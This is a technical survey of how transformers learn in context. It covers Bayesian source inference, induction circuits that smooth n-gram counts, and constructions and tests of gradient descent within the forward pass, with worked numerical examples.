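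When the statistics of the source don't depend on position, $h_\ell$ never rises as $\ell$ grows, so the loss of a perfectly trained model either falls with more context or stays level. If every sequence came from the same biased coin, earlier tosses wouldn't help predict the next one, and the loss would stay level. If the only rule were that a 1 can't follow another 1, the loss would reach its floor after a single token, and the token-loss difference between positions 50 and 500 would be zero. The loss keeps falling for longer when the data is a non-ergodic mixture, meaning that different sequences come from different sources and no single sequence is representative of the whole collection. Web text is such a mixture because it combines many languages, genres and authors.

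Nobody knows the minimum possible loss for web text, so researchers can't calculate how close a large language model is to it. Loss curves already show that these models use their context, and the proof explains why this ability should appear without special training, and in other architectures too.

To test the theory, Riechers and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on sequences from $N$ coins with evenly spaced probabilities of heads. The measured losses followed the predicted curves. With only a few coins, the excess over the final loss falls exponentially, because the model only has to work out which of them it is seeing. As $N$ grows, the excess after $\ell$ tosses approaches $1/(2\ell)$, so halving it takes twice as many tosses. In that limit, the best probability of heads after $r$ heads in $\ell$ tosses is

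$$\frac{r+1}{\ell+2},$$

the observed share after adding one imaginary heads and one imaginary tails.

For an individual source, however, the expected loss can rise before it falls. For example, suppose the possible sources are three coins that land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the sequence comes from the fair one. Whichever way the first toss lands, it makes one of the biased coins look more likely, so the expected loss rises from 0.693 on the first toss to 0.707 on the second, and later falls. Performance on one source therefore depends on which others were in the training data.

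Another experiment by Riechers and colleagues shows that the argument implies little about mechanism. In half of the artificial texts, "Mr." was always followed by "Wonka", and in the other half by "Dursley". Filler words separated the names. A two-layer transformer's predictions were uncertain for the first name in a text and confident for later ones, which an induction head could achieve by copying. The researchers also trained a recurrent neural network, which cannot contain induction heads because it reads one token at a time and has no attention. It reached almost the same loss as the transformer at every position.

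### Bayesian inference about the source

The coin calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule. The model starts with a prior probability for each coin, updates it after every toss, and averages the coins' predictions with the updated weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already proposed that few-shot learning works in the same way. In their account a hidden concept $\theta$ determines how each training document unfolds. Biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that has learned the distribution of documents exactly will complete a prompt according to

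$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta.$$

With more demonstrations, the second factor should concentrate on the concept they share, so the model selects a concept it already has.

A few-shot prompt is not an ordinary document, though. Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", with each piece on its own line. A biography hardly ever jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each demonstration is evidence for the right concept, but each unnatural join could be evidence for a wrong one. Their main theorem requires the evidence to outweigh the joins for every wrong concept $\theta$:

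$$\sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the right concept, and the sum runs over the tokens of one demonstration. $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the average evidence, in nats, that the $j$-th token provides for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The two terms on the right limit the misleading evidence that can come from the start of a demonstration and from the delimiter between demonstrations, such as a new line.

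Suppose each demonstration provides 2 nats of evidence against a wrong concept, and each join between demonstrations cancels at most 1.5 nats. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept by at least $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ on average, and ten multiply them by at least about 148. If a join could cancel 2.5 nats, the theorem would guarantee nothing. When each demonstration provides more evidence than a join can cancel, the model's most likely answer becomes the correct one as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more tokens, and both the inputs and the answers provide evidence.

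Xie and colleagues tested this on artificial documents from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states at random and emits a token from each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as they had predicted. It did not rise when all training documents came from a single concept, when the training data used random transitions (although this data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens), or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

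The theorem can't explain some of their other results. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss of 1.33 nats, but their few-shot accuracies were 81.2% and 84.7%. A recurrent network had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 95.8%. The theorem assumes a model that fits the training distribution perfectly, so its predictions would be determined even for very improbable prompts. Real models only come close to this fit, and their predictions on sequences that hardly ever occur in ordinary documents barely affect the average loss. Few-shot prompts are such sequences, so models with equal loss can handle them differently.

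Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how close trained transformers come to the ideal Bayesian predictor. They trained one two-layer model on two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with every probability from 0 to 1. On sequences from the first two coins, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's (one bit is 0.693 nats). Bayes' rule predicts a difference of 2.290 bits.

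The match was worse when the structure was harder to find. In one of the artificial languages, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of hidden symbols. The two symbols change independently, and the assignment of tokens to pairs is different in every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's loss is still 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that has the true probabilities. The two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, slightly more than the 0.124 of a Bayesian calculation that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer models trained on four times as many sequences reached 0.040. The theory gives the same target for both sizes, so only the experiment could show that two layers were not enough with the training they received.

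Feder and Urbanke also tested transformers on sequences that broke a rule the models had learned. They trained the models on a similar language with 64 tokens assigned to fixed pairs, then shuffled the tokens in the test sequences. On these sequences, an ideal predictor that still relied on the old pairs had a loss of 2.299 bits per token, and the transformer had a loss of 2.309. This match is stronger evidence for the Bayesian account than a good fit on familiar data, because the transformer also made errors of the predicted size.

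### Sources that were absent from training

The necessity argument covers only the distribution a model was trained on. An ideal predictor for the coins with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would do badly on a fair coin. It would soon assign almost all probability to one of its two coins, and its expected loss would climb towards $-\tfrac12 \ln 0.9 - \tfrac12 \ln 0.1 = 1.20$ nats. If it ignored the context, its expected loss would stay at 0.693 nats.

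Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analyse this problem for documents whose tokens come independently from one of $D$ topics. A topic is a fixed distribution over $K$ tokens. A specialised predictor stores all $D$ topics and works out which of them the document belongs to, so its excess loss falls exponentially with context. The alternative is to count. If token $a$ has occurred $C_a$ times among $t$ tokens, this predictor gives it a probability of

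$$\frac{C_a + 1}{t + K},$$

the same rule as for the coins, with $K$ outcomes instead of two. Its excess loss falls only as $(K-1)/(2t)$, but it works equally well on topics that the model has never encountered.

With a finite number of topics, the specialised predictor minimises the training loss, but Cagnetta and Christensen find that transformers learn to count first. The counting rule is a linear function of the counts. For $K$ tokens, it has about $K^2$ numbers to learn, however many topics there are. Storing $D$ topics takes $D(K-1)$ numbers, or 15,872 for 512 topics and 32 tokens. In a one-layer transformer trained on this case, the loss on new topics first fell towards that of the counting rule, then rose as the model specialised, while the loss on the training topics kept falling.

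For this data, a model that minimises the training loss therefore loses the ability to adapt to new topics. Specialisation requires far more than $DK$ training tokens, where $DK$ is how many numbers describe the topics. It is unclear how to count the sources of web text, so the result does not show which predictor a large language model would approach.

The theory of Xie and colleagues also doesn't cover finite training data or short prompts, and its theorem requires an unlimited number of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives error bounds that depend on both the number and length of the training prompts. These bounds are for transformers with uniform attention, which weight all earlier positions equally and so cannot search for a matching token as an induction head does.

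### An induction circuit that smooths its counts

An induction head raises the logit of the token that followed the current token earlier in the context. Counting these earlier continuations and nothing else gives poor probability estimates. If "b" followed "a" all four times "a" appeared earlier, a strict count gives every other continuation a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite if one of them occurs. Matching longer contexts makes this worse because exact repetitions become rare.

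D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that a two-layer induction circuit can do better. They study sequences in which the next token depends on the previous $k$ tokens, with different probabilities in each sequence. The first layer of their circuit has $k$ heads, each of which copies the token from a fixed distance back, so that every position also holds the $k$ tokens before it. A single head in the second layer compares these with the last $k$ tokens of the sequence. Each place at which the two agree adds to the attention score, and the probability of token $m$ is its share of the head's attention-weighted average:

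$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{\beta_M} N_M}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- $M$ is a set of places, out of the $k$, at which an earlier context agrees with the current one. The sum runs over all such sets, from no agreement to full agreement.
- $N_M(m)$ is the number of earlier contexts that agree in exactly the places in $M$ and had $m$ as their next token, and $N_M$ is the same number for all next tokens together.
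- $\beta_M$ is the sum of $\beta_r$ over the places $r$ in $M$, where $\beta_r$ is the amount that agreement at place $r$ adds to the attention score.
- $\kappa$ is the attention score of a special token at the beginning of the sequence. Without such a token, $e^\kappa$ is zero.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a context length of one, and the sequence "b b b a a b a b a b a". The current token is the final "a". After the earlier occurrences of "a", the next token was "a" once and "b" three times. After "b" it was "a" four times and "b" twice. Writing $w = e^\beta$ for the weight of a match, the formula becomes

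$$P(\text{b}) = \frac{e^\kappa/2 + 3w + 2}{e^\kappa + 4w + 6}.$$

| Match weight $w$ | Pseudo-count $e^\kappa$ | $P(\text{b})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5/10 = 0.500 |
| 4 | 0 | 14/22 = 0.636 |
| infinite | 0 | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| 4 | 2 | 15/24 = 0.625 |

The match weight depends on the scale of the attention scores. With a weight of 1, the head ignores the current token and returns the overall share of "b". With an infinite weight, it counts only exact matches, like the literal induction head. Weights in between mix the two estimates. Statistical language models from before neural networks used a similar technique, Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, but with mixing proportions fixed in advance, whereas the attention circuit's proportions depend on the sequence. If the current context has never occurred before, there are no exact matches to count, so partial matches determine the prediction.

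The beginning-of-sequence token provides a second kind of smoothing. In the construction, its vector is an equal mixture of all tokens, so attention to it adds the same amount to every count. With two tokens in the vocabulary, a pseudo-count of 2 adds 1 to each count. This may also explain why the transformers in the coin experiments of Riechers and colleagues could not fit the first few positions, even roughly, until each sequence began with such a token. At those positions the context holds little or no evidence, so a good prediction depends mostly on the prior, which attention can read from the special token.

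The ideal estimate, for comparison, is the Bayesian prediction. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand and independent of one another, it adds 1 to each exact count, which gives $P(\text{b}) = (3+1)/(4+2) = 0.667$. The circuit reproduces this rule exactly in the limit if the match weight goes to infinity and the pseudo-count grows in proportion to it, since a fixed pseudo-count would become negligible. Without the special token, the circuit can only approximate the rule. D'Angelo and colleagues derive a formula for a suitable match weight. For the 11 tokens above, the formula gives a weight of 5.5 and the circuit then predicts 0.661. The recommended weight rises with sequence length because exact matches become more plentiful and the circuit relies less on inexact ones.

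They compared the theory with trained models on sequences with five tokens and a context length of two. Some were ordinary two-layer transformers with an MLP and normalisation, and others had a simplified design that keeps each head's output separate. On data with independent transition probabilities, models without the special token approached the ideal prediction by also attending to partial matches. Models with the token came close to the ideal at all sequence lengths.

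D'Angelo and colleagues generated another dataset in which contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations. The constructed circuit, with only its two $\beta$ values trained, did as well as transformers in which all weights were trainable. All of them clearly beat rules that add a constant to the exact counts. The trained models also gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token than on the older one, which suits data generated this way.

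The attention patterns also matched the construction. First-layer heads copied from one and two positions back, and the second-layer head spread its attention over full and partial matches. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the match in predictions alone, since a different computation might have produced similar probabilities. But parts of the construction were built into the experiments. The special token had the construction's neutral vector. The appendix shows the weights of a model without the special token, but that model's first layer was initialized as copying heads, so the first half of the circuit did not have to be learned in training.

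The theorem only shows that suitable weights exist. It applies to the simplified design, which has no MLPs and takes probabilities directly from the attention average instead of computing logits. D'Angelo and colleagues leave the best values of $\beta$ and $\kappa$, deeper models and natural text as open problems. The estimator is also of little use for abstractive tasks, because an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as "Cairo", would get the same small share of the pseudo-count as every other absent token.

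### What training finds in one attention layer

A proof that training leads to a mechanism has to follow gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This is much harder than writing down weights that implement the mechanism, and so far it has required very simple models. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes gradient descent for a single attention layer in which only the query-key weights change.

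They show that such a layer learns to select some tokens and then mix them. For example, three training sequences might end in "d". After "a b d" the next token is "a", and after "b c d" it is "b" in one sequence and "c" in the other. The priorities come from a graph with an arrow from each sequence's correct next token to each of the other tokens in its input. One arrow goes from "a" to "b", and arrows go in both directions between "b" and "c". When "d" is the current token, "a" therefore has priority over "b", while "b" and "c" have equal priority. After enough training, the layer attends only to "a" if "a" is present, and in "b c d" it divides its attention equally between "b" and "c". The priorities also carry over to new combinations, so in "a c d" the layer selects "a", although "a" and "c" never occurred together in training.

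The two steps correspond to two parts of the weight matrix:

$$W \approx C\, W_{\text{hard}} + W_{\text{soft}}.$$

The factor $C$ grows without limit, because a larger gap between the scores of "a" and "b" always lowers the loss. The softmax weight on lower-priority tokens therefore tends to zero. $W_{\text{soft}}$ settles at finite values, which determine the mixture among tokens of equal priority. The predicted direction of $W_{\text{hard}}$ is that of the smallest matrix that gives each preferred token a score at least 1 higher than the tokens below it. This is the same kind of solution as in a support vector machine, an older classification method. In 100 random examples with six tokens, the trained weights had an average correlation of about 0.987 with this prediction after 4,000 steps.

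The theorem holds from any starting point, but it relies on the strong assumptions that the layer that turns the attention output into a prediction is fixed and already aligned with the token embeddings, and that the correct next token always occurs in the input. When Li and colleagues relaxed the condition on the prediction layer or changed the loss function, gradient descent often reached a different solution that was only locally optimal. Even under the original assumptions, the attention layer learns fixed priorities from its training data, so it could not learn from a new text that "pen" follows "foil", as a two-layer induction circuit can.

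An and Huang (2026), in *Exact theory of next-token prediction*, study how much data a single attention head needs to learn to reproduce the output of a "teacher" head of the same form. Neither head has a softmax, and each has a weight matrix that is zero off the diagonal. Each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers from a normal distribution. For very large $D$, An and Huang calculate the average test error exactly, and simulations with $D = 500$ agree with the formulas. They derived their results with extensive help from the AI models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

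If the teacher's outputs contain noise and nothing limits the size of the student's weights, the test error shows double descent, falling as data is added, rising to a peak, and then falling again. Each training sequence of $N$ tokens provides $N$ independent equations for the $D$ unknown weights. The peak comes when there are as many equations as unknowns, at $P = D/N$ training sequences. With $D = 500$, this means 100 sequences of five tokens or 50 sequences of ten. At that point the student has just enough weights to fit all the data exactly, including the noise, which distorts the weights. With more data the noise begins to average out.

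In one case with five tokens and little noise, the formula gives an error of 1 with no data, 0.56 at 80% of the critical amount and 0.91 at 90%. Any penalty on large weights removes the infinite peak. Without noise, the error has no peak and falls in a straight line to zero at $P = D/N$.

Despite the paper's title, the target is the teacher's output vector, not the next token. The tokens are random and independent, so the context contains no information about which token comes next. The theory therefore doesn't predict where the peak would be in language models, which have to learn from statistical dependencies between tokens that it leaves out.

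## Gradient descent within the forward pass: a construction and its tests

An induction circuit predicts by reusing tokens that are already in the context. But suppose a prompt contains the number pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. The natural answer is 6, which doesn't appear in the prompt. One way to get it is to fit a line $y = wx$ to the two pairs and evaluate it at $x = 3$. Since 2022, several groups have proposed that transformers do something like this in the forward pass, the computation that turns the prompt into a prediction. The transformer's activations would fit a much smaller model to the demonstrations, while its weights stay fixed.

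### One attention layer as one gradient step

For $N$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, half the mean squared error of the line is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} x_i\,(y_i - w x_i).$$

If $w$ starts at 0, the two demonstrations give $\Delta w = \eta\,(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2)/2 = 5\eta$. With a step size of $\eta = 0.4$, the weight moves to 2 and the prediction for the query 3 is 6. With $\eta = 0.2$, the weight moves only to 1 and the prediction is 3.

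von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can make the same prediction without ever writing down $w$. After one step from zero, the prediction for a query $x$ is

$$\Delta w\, x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\, x).$$

This has the form of an attention head. The key is $x_i$, the query is $x$, the value is $y_i$, and the output matrix multiplies the weighted sum of the values by $\eta/N$. In the example, the match scores are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the weighted sum is $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$. Multiplying this by $0.4/2$ gives 6, and by $0.2/2$ gives 3. For vector inputs, the only change is that the product $x_i\,x$ becomes a dot product.

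Unlike a standard transformer, the construction stores a complete input-output pair in each token and uses linear attention, where the raw scores serve as weights without a softmax. A softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, giving an average of 3.9. No softmax weights could produce an average above 4, the larger of the two values. The output matrix could scale the average up, but the same factor would have to work for every prompt.

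For a starting weight $w_0$ other than zero, the value becomes the current error $y_i - w_0 x_i$. The layer also updates the demonstrations by subtracting from each target the part that the new weight already predicts. After a step of 0.2, the targets 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind moves the implied weight from 1 to 1.5 and the prediction from 3 to 4.5, and a third moves the prediction to 5.25. So a stack of layers can perform a series of gradient steps.

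The step size is part of the layer's fixed weights, so it can't suit every prompt. A step of 0.4 is ideal for the inputs 1 and 2. With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step would overshoot to a weight of 4, giving a prediction of 12 instead of 6. Training therefore has to set a step size that works well on average.

### Comparing trained layers with the construction

To test whether training finds these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression tasks. Each prompt had ten demonstrations with ten-dimensional inputs, and a newly drawn weight vector determined the answers. They then compared the trained layer with a constructed layer in which they had tuned only the step size.

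On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers had the same loss. The researchers also compared the derivative of each prediction with respect to the query. Because the prediction is linear in the query, this derivative is the weight vector that the layer has implicitly fitted to the demonstrations. The two layers' vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Both losses also rose steeply when the inputs were much larger than in training, because the learned step was then too long.

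The comparison of weights is stronger evidence, because two different algorithms could agree on all these tests. A linear layer's output depends only on the query-key product and the output-value product, and it stays the same if one grows and the other shrinks in proportion. After the researchers corrected for this scale, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones, and a layer whose weights were the average of the two had the same loss as either. The match depended on varied training data, and layers trained on a small fixed set of tasks did not resemble gradient descent. Sander and Peyré (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, cite several proofs of the match for one linear layer, including that in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). "Preconditioned" means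 that the step size varies by direction.

Deeper models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To describe them, von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every layer:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j.$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the demonstration inputs. If the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, a step size that suits the first direction is too small for the second. The transformation reduces this mismatch by changing the curvature of the loss in each direction, which determines the best step size there, from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, close to a value found in trained models, curvatures of 1 and 5 become 0.81 and 1.25, so a single step size works fairly well in both directions.

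The predictions of a five-layer model matched those of GD++ almost perfectly once each layer had its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$. But the weights no longer passed the averaging test, because the loss rose even with the simple correction for scale. The evidence for this model is therefore mainly that its outputs match those of GD++ with ten tuned parameters.

Standard transformer components made the match with gradient descent worse. One softmax head could not reproduce a gradient step, but two heads came much closer. When an attention score $s$ is small, $e^s \approx 1 + s$, so softmax attention is roughly linear attention plus an unwanted constant, which a second head can subtract. The trained weights showed this cancellation. Layer normalisation reduced both performance and similarity to gradient descent.

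With an MLP in front of the attention layer, the method can also fit nonlinear functions, because the attention layer can then fit a linear model to the MLP's output. Von Oswald and colleagues demonstrated this on sine waves, where the trained transformer closely matched a network whose final layer had been updated by one gradient step.

In another experiment, inputs and outputs were in separate tokens, as they would be in text. A two-layer transformer matched one gradient step rather than two. Just before its performance jumped to that level, the output of its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The first layer apparently joined each input to its output, much as the previous-token head does in an induction circuit, leaving only the second layer for the gradient step.

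### Sequences generated by a fixed matrix

All these models had trained on regression prompts. A language model trains on every next token in a sequence, and nobody marks which tokens are inputs and which are answers. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, studied a simple case of this kind, in which each token is a vector and

$$s_{t+1} = W s_t.$$

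The matrix $W$ stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences, so the model has to estimate it from the context. Each pair of neighbouring tokens serves as a demonstration, with $s_t$ as the input and $s_{t+1}$ as the output.

If every token already contains its predecessor, the best single layer of linear attention takes one gradient step from zero. Sander and colleagues proved this for matrices that commute, such as rotations in the same plane, and for attention matrices with a restricted form.

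Without the predecessor in each token, they found a different solution. For rotations by an angle $\theta$, the best layer uses a formula from trigonometry:

$$s_{t+1} = 2\cos\theta\; s_t - s_{t-1}.$$

The dot product of two neighbouring tokens of length one is $\cos\theta$. For a rotation by 60 degrees, $2\cos\theta$ is 1, so after (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) the next token is the second minus the first, (−0.5, 0.866). The prediction is exact and involves no gradient descent. To make this possible, Sander and colleagues read the output from the second-to-last position and let that position attend to the last token, which ordinary models don't allow. Still, the example shows that a small change in how the input is presented can change which algorithm is best.

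They also tested whether language resembles such sequences. They took GPT-2's embeddings of *Moby Dick* in runs of five tokens and fitted a matrix to the four transitions in each run. Noticeable errors were four times as common when they shuffled the tokens. This is weak support, because a matrix acting on 1,280-dimensional vectors can fit four transitions exactly unless a token recurs with a different neighbour. The test therefore mostly measures how often tokens recur in this way.

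### Mesa-optimization in two stages

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained complete transformers, with softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalisation, on similar sequences. They call the result mesa-optimization, a term for an optimisation algorithm that a network acquires through training and then runs itself. In their account it has two stages, one that groups neighbouring tokens and one that fits a model to the groups.

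They tested the first stage with linear probes, which are linear functions trained to read a given quantity from a model's activations. In the trained model, a probe could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. It recovered older tokens poorly when the current token contained everything needed to predict the next one. When each token revealed only part of the underlying state, the probe could recover several earlier tokens, which are needed to estimate the full state.

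The second stage improves on plain gradient steps. A causal model, in which no position can attend to later ones, has a problem with a simple stack of gradient layers, because the early demonstrations get their updates from less data than the late ones. von Oswald and colleagues therefore proposed that most layers prepare the query instead, by approximating

$$\left(S S^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} s_t,$$

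where the columns of $S$ are the earlier inputs and $1/\lambda$ is a small penalty on large weights. One gradient step then gives the least-squares solution, which is the best-fitting linear model apart from the effect of the penalty. In the example with the number pairs, and without the penalty, the early layers would divide the query 3 by $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ to get 0.6. The last layer would then compute $0.6 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 6$. Unlike a fixed step size, this also works for the demonstrations (1, 2) and (3, 6).

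In the trained models, probes for both the next token and the prepared query became more accurate with depth and with longer context. The prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also followed almost the same curves as those of the proposed algorithm run for three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, so the agreement wasn't simply a result of fitting it to the transformers.

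On such data, an induction head would instead answer the query 3 with something close to 4, the answer to the most similar input. Such matching gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, because close matches become rare, while least squares is hardly affected. Matching also depends on a sharply nonlinear softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its output. Replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss, provided the tokens had enough dimensions, but the first layer, which does the grouping, could not be linear. The mechanism thus shares the grouping step with an induction circuit but not the matching step that follows.

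They then gave the trained models few-shot regression prompts, a format absent from training. Predictions improved with more demonstrations but fell short of ordinary regression, because the grouping stage joins every token to the next, including each answer to the unrelated input that follows. In the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, the model would fit the unintended pairs 2→2 and 4→3 as well as the intended pairs 1→2 and 2→4. The least-squares weight for these four pairs is 1.04, which gives a prediction of 3.12 instead of 6. Adding a specially trained separator token after each pair reduced the problem considerably.

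### From regression to language

Some of the original objections are now weaker. Softmax attention does not rule out such algorithms. Sander and Peyré give explicit weights with which softmax layers learn certain linear and periodic sequences from the context, though their guarantee holds in the limit of many layers and long sequences. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that for linear regression, if prompts are long enough, a trained softmax layer comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, as a linear layer does. Few-shot prompts contain only a handful of demonstrations, so they are far from that limit.

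The choice of training task is a more serious problem. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task, which the construction proves, from the claim that pretraining on text produces such weights. A model trained only on regression prompts provides little evidence for the second claim, because its training rewards only a good regression algorithm. The mesa-optimization experiments partly address this problem by training on next-token prediction, but their few-shot tasks used the same kind of random matrix as the training sequences. Their tokens were also continuous vectors, without the grammar or factual content of text.

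Shen and colleagues also object that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's real matrices are far less sparse. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only the products of the matrices need to match the construction. Rotating queries and keys together leaves every match score unchanged but fills in many of the zeros in the matrices, and a different choice of coordinates in the residual stream can fill in the rest.

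Shen and colleagues have a better argument, based on the order of demonstrations. A gradient step on all demonstrations at once gives the same result in any order, but a language model's output depends on their order in the prompt. The researchers put eight news-classification demonstrations into ten different orders. LLaMA's output probabilities varied more across these orders when the demonstrations were in its prompt than when the researchers fine-tuned it on them, even with variants of gradient descent that process examples one after another.

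This sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole batch, though causal attention can itself introduce order effects. For example, with the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 3) and two causal layers that each multiply their sums by 0.1, the prediction for the query 3 is 3.78 in this order and 3.84 in the reverse order. The predictions differ because the first demonstration in each prompt is updated without access to the second. Nobody has shown that such effects are large enough to explain the sensitivity of real models.

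### Tests on pretrained language models

The most direct tests compare in-context learning with actual fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. They test a claim Dai and colleagues made in 2023, that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the language model itself. This is a stronger claim than the construction, in which the gradient step changes a small linear model that exists only in the activations.

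Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight demonstrations from four classification datasets, then compared its predictions with those of the original model given the same demonstrations in its prompt. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the ten most likely next tokens, and the similarity of those tokens' probabilities. The fine-tuned and prompted models differed clearly on all three measures. Fine-tuning on eight demonstrations reached only 42% accuracy on news classification. It took 512 to reach 69%, which is comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. The two models' top ten tokens also overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders.

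Part of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Models fine-tuned with different step sizes and for different lengths of time also had little overlap with one another, so a low score against one of them doesn't rule out every form of gradient descent. Fine-tuning for 200 passes over eight examples can also cause overfitting, whereas a forward pass could carry out only a few steps of gradient descent. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap when they updated only the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not test every subset of weights.

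In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, using the same 1.3-billion-parameter language models. For each attention layer, Dai and colleagues had measured the similarity between the change in output caused by demonstrations in the prompt and the change caused by fine-tuning on them. Their score normalised the outputs before subtracting, and Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes could then reach a similarity of 0.25.

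Without that flaw, the scores were low, and networks with random weights scored about as well as trained ones. On one dataset of film reviews, the trained model scored 0.05 and the untrained one 0.09, even though an untrained network can't learn in context. On a second measure, based on changes in attention scores, the trained model scored clearly higher on some datasets (0.31 against 0.05 on one) but no higher on others.

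Deutch and colleagues noted that each layer's output in a forward pass depends only on earlier layers, while in ordinary fine-tuning the gradient for a layer's weights also depends on later layers. They therefore tested a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still too low to support an equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent.

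A more recent reply avoids the comparison with fine-tuning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a context on a transformer layer is always equal to some change in the weights of its MLP. Suppose that the attention output is $a$ without the context and $a + \delta$ with it, and that $W$ is the MLP's first matrix. The required change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

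because then $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta)$. With single numbers, if $a = 2$, $\delta = 1$ and $W = 5$, the change is 2.5, and $7.5 \times 2$ equals $5 \times 3$. As the model reads more tokens, the successive changes can be written as gradient steps.

The identity is exact, but it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it can't explain why some models learn in context and others don't. Dherin and colleagues say that the gradient form follows from algebra and that the model never computes the update. The change also depends on the query, so the identity doesn't give a single updated model that could answer every question. In their experiments on transformers trained on linear regression, the implied changes point in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. This result is informative about regression models, but the experiments didn't test language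 models.

*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tests a pretrained language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, on the original regression task and compares its error with those of one gradient step and GD++. This avoids testing a model on the task it was trained on, but equal errors would still not show which algorithm the model used.

### Outputs, weights and intermediate states

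Matching outputs show that two procedures compute the same function on the inputs tested, but several different procedures can often do so. For example, one gradient step from zero gives the same result as kernel smoothing, an older method that adds up the known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query. In the mesa-optimization experiments, the least-squares solution is also the most probable model under Bayes' rule. The Bayesian account is compatible with the optimisation account there, because the first describes the best prediction and the second describes the steps towards it. Output tests are more useful for ruling algorithms out than for identifying the one in use, and they can rule out more when they include unusual inputs on which the candidates disagree.

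If a trained model's weights match those of the construction, the two compute the same thing on every input, including untested ones. For one linear attention layer, this evidence is about as good as it could be. The weights of deeper models are harder to interpret. In a six-layer linear model, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head with 16 numbers and lose almost no performance, but they found the resulting formula difficult to connect to their proposed algorithm.

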